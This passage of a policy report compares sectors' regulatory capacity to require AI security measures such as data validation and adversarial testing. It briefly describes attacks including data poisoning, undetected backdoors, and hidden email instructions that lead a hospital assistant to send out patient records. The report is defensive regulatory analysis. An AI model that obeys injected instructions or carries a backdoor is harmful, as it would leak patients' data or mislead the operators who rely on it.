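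These fines would deter a provider only if it expected someone to check. A provider with a turnover of €20 million would face a maximum fine of €600,000. Skipping all the work on data and robustness would save it roughly €13,500 a year, based on the study for the European Commission. If it expected the maximum fine, a chance of just over 2% of being caught each year would make skipping the work unprofitable. With a more realistic first fine of €50,000, the chance would have to be 27%. An authority with few AI specialists might be able to catch 2% of violators a year, but probably not 27%.

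Outside assessment makes it harder to fake a test, but there may not be enough assessors. In its 2024 rule for CMMC, the certification scheme now partly on hold, the Pentagon estimated that about 76,600 organisations would eventually need an outside assessment. In autumn 2025, about 80 companies were authorised to do them. Certificates last three years, so each company would have had to complete about 320 assessments a year, or more than one every working day. The number of assessors would have grown, and the Pentagon had planned to phase in the requirement. But these assessors check security controls such as encryption and access rights, and very few are qualified to attack a machine-learning model.

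A universal testing duty would need thousands of such people. CISA's proposed incident-reporting rule would cover 316,000 organisations. If each had one AI system that needed a 30-hour test every year, the work would occupy about 5,900 full-time testers. Testing each product once for all its buyers would require far fewer.

A regulator could assign assessors itself to protect their independence. It could also accept self-assessment from most companies and audit a random few. If it has few staff, random audits are probably better for low-risk forecasting systems, and outside tests are probably better for agents that read messages from strangers.

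### Whether anyone would report a poisoned model

CIRCIA, the incident-reporting law, would require critical infrastructure organisations to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing they had happened, according to MeriTalk. The final rule was still under White House review in November, so its wording could differ from the 2024 proposal.

The proposal's definition of an incident is broad enough to cover some cases of data poisoning, though it doesn't single them out. According to National Law Review, an incident must actually jeopardise an information system, or the integrity, confidentiality or availability of the information on it, "without lawful authority". It must also be substantial, for example by seriously affecting safety or disrupting operations.

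| Event | Would the proposed rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| An intruder alters a utility's meter archive, and the bad forecasts lead to power cuts | Almost certainly |
| Staff find the altered archive before anyone trains on it | It is an incident, but perhaps not a substantial one |
| Hidden instructions in an email make a hospital assistant send out many patient records | Probably, because of the lost confidentiality |
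| A developer collects poisoned pages from the public web | Doubtful, because nobody broke into its systems |
| A backdoor stays unnoticed | No, because nobody has a reason to believe in an incident |

Courts could rule either way on the third and fourth rows. Someone who posts a false page on their own website has lawful authority over that page, but arguably not over a model later trained on it. CISA could settle the question by adding one sentence to the final rule or its guidance.

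CISA could enforce the new reporting rules by issuing subpoenas, and the government could go to court, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). Organisations would have to keep records of a reported incident for two years, which may be too short if someone discovers a backdoor in an old model three years later.

CISA's reporting form could also lose useful detail. The version released in November 2026 uses ATT&CK, a standard list of attackers' methods from the research organisation MITRE. ATT&CK has a category for tampering with stored data, which would fit the altered archive. MITRE has a separate list, ATLAS, for attacks on AI, and CISA and ASD's ACSC advise security teams to use both. If the form also used both, the government might get an idea of how often people attempt these attacks.

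### Designs that leave less to inspect

CISA and ASD's ACSC focus their advice on where a model is deployed and what it can access, and say little about making it resistant to attack. An inspector can check deployment and access much more easily than resistance.

The agencies divide industrial systems into levels. Sensors and valves are at the bottom, local controllers and control-room screens are above them, and business computers are at the top. Predictive models typically work at the lower levels, where they might look for faults in pump data. Language models usually work at the top, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

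For data that has to leave the plant, they prefer designs that send it out without giving the AI system lasting access back in. An attacker who took over the AI system could then produce bad advice but couldn't use the system's connection to open a valve. They also recommend a human decision before the AI takes control actions, and a fail-safe that returns the plant to conventional automation or manual control.

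An inspector can verify the one-way connection from a network diagram and a site visit, and can ask the operator to demonstrate the fail-safe. Neither check requires knowing whether the model has a backdoor. The weak point is the staff, who may no longer be able to run the plant well by hand after years of relying on the AI, so the agencies advise them to keep practising.

The guidance, which is not binding, also identifies two obstacles to formal certification. Existing international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and a model's decisions can be hard to trace in an audit. The agencies leave open whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial plants.

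### Electricity

Grid operators use AI in planning and live operation. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, covers forecasting and systems that give control-room staff real-time recommendations.

The American electricity regulator has strong legal powers, including fines that can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, which become binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC (2026) describes the cybersecurity standards, known as CIP, as results-based, meaning they don't prescribe a technology or method. A clause that named adversarial training would conflict with that approach, but the standards could easily accommodate a requirement for a threat model and a test.

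In the electricity sector, the limited scope of the rules is a bigger problem than the power to enforce them. The strictest CIP standards protect equipment whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. A real-time grid monitor might meet that test, but a system that forecasts tomorrow's load usually wouldn't. NERC's standards also cover only the high-voltage grid, so states mostly regulate local distribution networks.

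CIP also sorts systems into low, medium and high impact, with far fewer requirements for the low group. NERC concedes in its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) that most of the operational technology behind generation, transmission and grid balancing now falls outside the medium and high groups. It also found persistent gaps in basic security practices, such as tracking and patching devices. FERC has since approved a stronger standard for low-impact systems, CIP-003-11, which adds password protections and intrusion detection, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*. Neither measure would reveal false readings from a trusted supplier.

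Existing standards could cover some data validation with few changes. Power companies already have to verify the source and integrity of software before they install it on medium- and high-impact systems, and a regulator could extend that check to model files. Weather feeds are harder to cover because they typically run one way, and according to pv magazine USA, the CIP-003-9 rules on suppliers' access cover two-way connections but not one-way data flows.

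Model updates can also fall outside the rules on change control. CIP-010 requires companies to record a baseline for each system, including its operating system, installed software and open network ports. Ampyx Cyber points out that a supplier can update a model on its own servers without altering anything in that baseline. The company's records would then appear to be in order even though the system behaved differently.

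Regulators are better equipped to enforce rules in the electricity sector than in most others. According to *FERC's 2025 Lessons Learned* by Industrial Defender, which sells compliance software, FERC's auditors request data, interview staff at several levels and watch equipment in operation. They run these audits every year, alongside the more routine ones by NERC's six regional bodies.

Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that in the latest audits, auditors also found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks that CIP covers. Companies generally controlled the tools but differed in how they handled the tools' access to protected systems and information. FERC gave general assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot as examples and treated them under the standard on access rights. Limiting access is a sensible start, but it doesn't show whether anyone has poisoned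 the assistant or could mislead it.

The same audits also found basic failures. One company ran a generating plant above the size threshold for more than a year before it registered with NERC. In two other cases, a parent company or contractor controlled generation for several companies from one centre. Together the plants met the medium-impact criteria, but each company had rated itself low-impact. Ratings could similarly understate the risk from an AI product that serves many small plants.

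The power industry doesn't see AI as the most urgent risk. Attacks on AI tools ranked 18th in a survey for NERC's roadmap, according to Texas RE (2026), one of the regional bodies. Given the gaps in patching, that ranking is defensible. But NERC ran the survey in July 2025, when power companies had much less experience with AI agents.

The rules may soon cover more supplier-run AI. NERC is exploring a separate "100-series" of standards for cloud services and other third-party systems. In *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects the series to affect audits and supplier contracts. Requirements for model updates and training records would fit naturally in these standards.

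### Water

Water companies can use AI to schedule pumps, find leaks and adjust chemical doses. A wrong dose can hurt people directly, so the case for protection is at least as strong as in electricity, but the law is much weaker.

In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check cybersecurity during sanitary surveys, the regular inspections of public water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, joined by two water industry associations. They argued that the EPA had created a new duty without legal authority or proper procedure. The associations added that sanitary inspectors weren't trained in cybersecurity. A federal appeals court paused the policy in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

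The EPA had asked only for ordinary cybersecurity checks. Requiring threat models and poisoning tests under the same legal theory would presumably fare no better, and inspectors who normally look at wells and storage tanks would be even less able to judge the results.

Under a 2018 law, water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must still assess their risks, including those to their computer systems, and certify to the EPA every five years that they have done so. The EPA could publish advice on including AI in that assessment without waiting for Congress. But most of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems are too small for the law to apply, and compliance among the rest is poor. In May 2024, the EPA said that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 had violated the law's basic requirements.

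Recent attacks also suggest that AI isn't the place to start. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. CISA said they had probably exploited poor password security and an exposed internet connection.

The American Water Works Association, one of the groups that opposed the EPA's policy, has backed a bill to create a body that would write binding standards under EPA oversight, much as NERC does under FERC. The body would bring in people who know the industry, but NERC's audits took years to build up. In the EU, NIS2 already covers larger drinking water suppliers. National authorities can inspect them and fine those in the most important group, with the maximum fine set at no less than €10 million or 2% of turnover.

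### Health

In healthcare, AI reads scans, predicts which patients will deteriorate and drafts notes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has power over the AI tools that count as medical devices, because manufacturers usually need its permission before selling them. By January 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices.

Since 2023, federal law has required makers of connected medical devices to give the FDA a list of software components and show reasonable assurance of cybersecurity. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices names data poisoning and model evasion among the threats that manufacturers should address. Guidance isn't binding, but an FDA reviewer can ask how a company dealt with these threats and delay its application until the answer is satisfactory. Manufacturers therefore have a stronger reason to follow it than most companies have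 to follow CISA's advice.

The FDA also has a practical way to handle retraining. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out how it intends to modify a model and test each new version. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Poisoning checks would fit well in such a plan.

The FDA has no authority over many systems used in hospitals, including assistants that only handle scheduling or billing. Another agency, ONC, certifies electronic health record software. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that a rule published in October removes the duty to provide "source attributes" for predictive tools, which included information about how a developer had trained and tested its model. The rule also removes the related risk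 management duties, but keeps all of ONC's privacy and security criteria. From 28 December 2026, hospitals will no longer get the source attribute information automatically, though they can still ask for it in a contract.

Hospitals can check some training data better than most organisations can because they have patient files to compare it with. Adversarial training is hard to justify for an AI system that reads medical scans on a closed network, but an assistant that reads referral letters from outside the hospital needs adversarial testing.

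### Finance

Bank supervisors have long inspected the models that banks use to score loans and detect fraud. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. Under it, banks were to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers challenge each one, and monitor results after release.

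The guidance also dealt sensibly with models that banks bought from suppliers. Banks were expected to ask the supplier for evidence of how it had developed and tested the product. If the supplier kept details secret, the bank was expected to rely more on its own tests, such as comparing the model's results with another model's. Any sector could adopt that approach for its suppliers' AI.

SR 11-7 was guidance, so a bank that departed from it wasn't breaking the law by doing so. But examiners can see a bank's internal records and order it to correct unsafe practices, so most banks take such guidance seriously. Model reviewers tend to look for honest mistakes, such as an outdated assumption about house prices, and many would need training to look for sabotage.

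In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial companies since January 2025 to manage the risks of their computer systems and report major incidents. Contracts for critical functions must let the company and its supervisor inspect and audit the supplier. At least every three years, the most important institutions must also let testers attack their live systems using methods based on real threats.

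DORA doesn't specifically require tests for data poisoning or adversarial examples, but a supervisor could ask the testers to include a fraud detector. This would be the easiest way to get an independent adaptive test without a new law. In November 2025 the European authorities designated 19 technology suppliers, including the largest cloud companies, for direct supervision. The authorities can now examine a shared supplier once, so each bank doesn't have to try alone.

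Adversarial testing suits fraud detection because criminals probe these systems every day, giving banks many real attacks to learn from. The main gap in enforcement is among small institutions. American bank regulators can examine many of the companies that serve banks, but the credit union regulator lost that power over credit unions' suppliers in 2002. A small credit union that buys its fraud detector may lack both the bargaining power to question the supplier and a regulator that can do so for it.

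### Transport

Transport has no single regulator, and the rules differ greatly between a car, a railway and a set of traffic lights.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall when it finds a safety defect, but it doesn't approve models before sale, and its cybersecurity advice is voluntary. The EU requires approval before sale. Under UN Regulation No. 155, which has covered all new vehicles sold there since July 2024, a manufacturer must show that it has a system for managing cybersecurity risks. The regulation deals mainly with vehicles' computers and communications, so an approval authority would have to interpret it broadly to ask for tests against attacks that involve neither, such as putting stickers on a stop sign.

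The Transportation Security Administration has issued binding cybersecurity directives for pipelines and railways since 2021, the year of the Colonial Pipeline attack. The directives cover ordinary measures such as separating networks, controlling access and patching. In 2024 the agency proposed turning the temporary directives into permanent rules. A railway that used AI to plan maintenance would have to protect its computers, but would face no specific requirement to protect the training data.

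Aviation regulators already demand strong evidence before anything flies. Their usual methods trace each line of critical software back to a written requirement, which doesn't work for a model that learned its behaviour from examples. Until they agree on a substitute, they can keep AI out of critical functions, which may be the most effective safeguard in any of the sectors.

The rules would be harder to enforce in city traffic departments. The EU's rules for high-risk AI will often cover systems that adjust traffic lights. In the United States, a city may buy the same system with no specific AI security requirement, and its traffic engineers are unlikely to know how to test it.

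Adversarial training is more useful in transport than in other sectors because so many transport AI systems rely on cameras in public places. The deployer is often a driver, so nearly all the duties have to fall on the manufacturer.

### Small operators and CISA's lost staff

A rule that a large power company could manage would be nearly impossible for a small water system to follow. The power company may have a security department, a compliance department and lawyers who negotiate with suppliers, while at the water system one person may look after the pumps, the network and the billing computer.

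It would be better to ask less of small operators than to exempt them altogether. An exemption would leave their customers unprotected, and attackers could compromise many operators at once through a shared supplier. A small operator can keep a list of its AI products, limit what they may do and practise working without them. The supplier could test the products, and the regulator could publish a list of those that passed.

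CISA has traditionally given free vulnerability scans and access to regional advisers to organisations that can't afford their own specialists, but it now has fewer staff to do this. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts* (2026), its workforce fell from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 in December, and declined further in 2026. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026) reports that nearly all of its senior officials had left by mid-2025.

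The government has started hiring again, although its budget proposal for 2027 would have cut nearly 900 more positions. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026) reports that CISA had added more than 200 people by late November and expected to add over 400 more in the following months. Lawmakers heard at a congressional hearing that month that CISA still had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. If CISA makes all the planned hires and nobody else leaves, it will have roughly 2,700 to 2,900 staff, depending on whether the figure given at the hearing already included the first 200 hires.

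Even at its old size, CISA could not have inspected 316,000 organisations, and CIRCIA wouldn't require it to. But CISA would have to read the reports, recognise the few that involve AI and warn others in time. Its new recruits will need experience and security clearances, and about 250 of them were still waiting for clearances in September.

### The sectors compared

The ratings for technical fit below are judgements about typical systems. "Adversarial training" includes adversarial testing where a deployer can't retrain the model.

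| Sector | Legal power | Fit of data validation | Fit of adversarial training | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Strong for the high-voltage grid; weak for local networks | Good: known meters and physical limits | Poor for load forecasts; better for grid monitors and assistants | The strictest standards miss most operational technology |
| Water | Weak in the US; stronger in the EU under NIS2 | Good in principle, but many systems keep few records | Poor: backup sensors and dose limits are simpler | Small operators and no effective US cybersecurity regulator |
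| Health | Strong for medical devices; weak for other hospital software | Good for scans with patient files; harder for old or bought data | Mixed: lost accuracy can harm patients | Many AI tools are not medical devices |
| Finance | Strong for banks; binding rules in the EU under DORA | Good: banks already keep transaction records and model inventories | Good for fraud detection, with realistic limits on what criminals can change | Reviewers trained to find mistakes rather than sabotage; small institutions |
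| Transport | Varies from advance approval to voluntary advice | Fair: plenty of sensor data, but from many sources | Good for cameras and sign readers | Divided responsibility and no common test |
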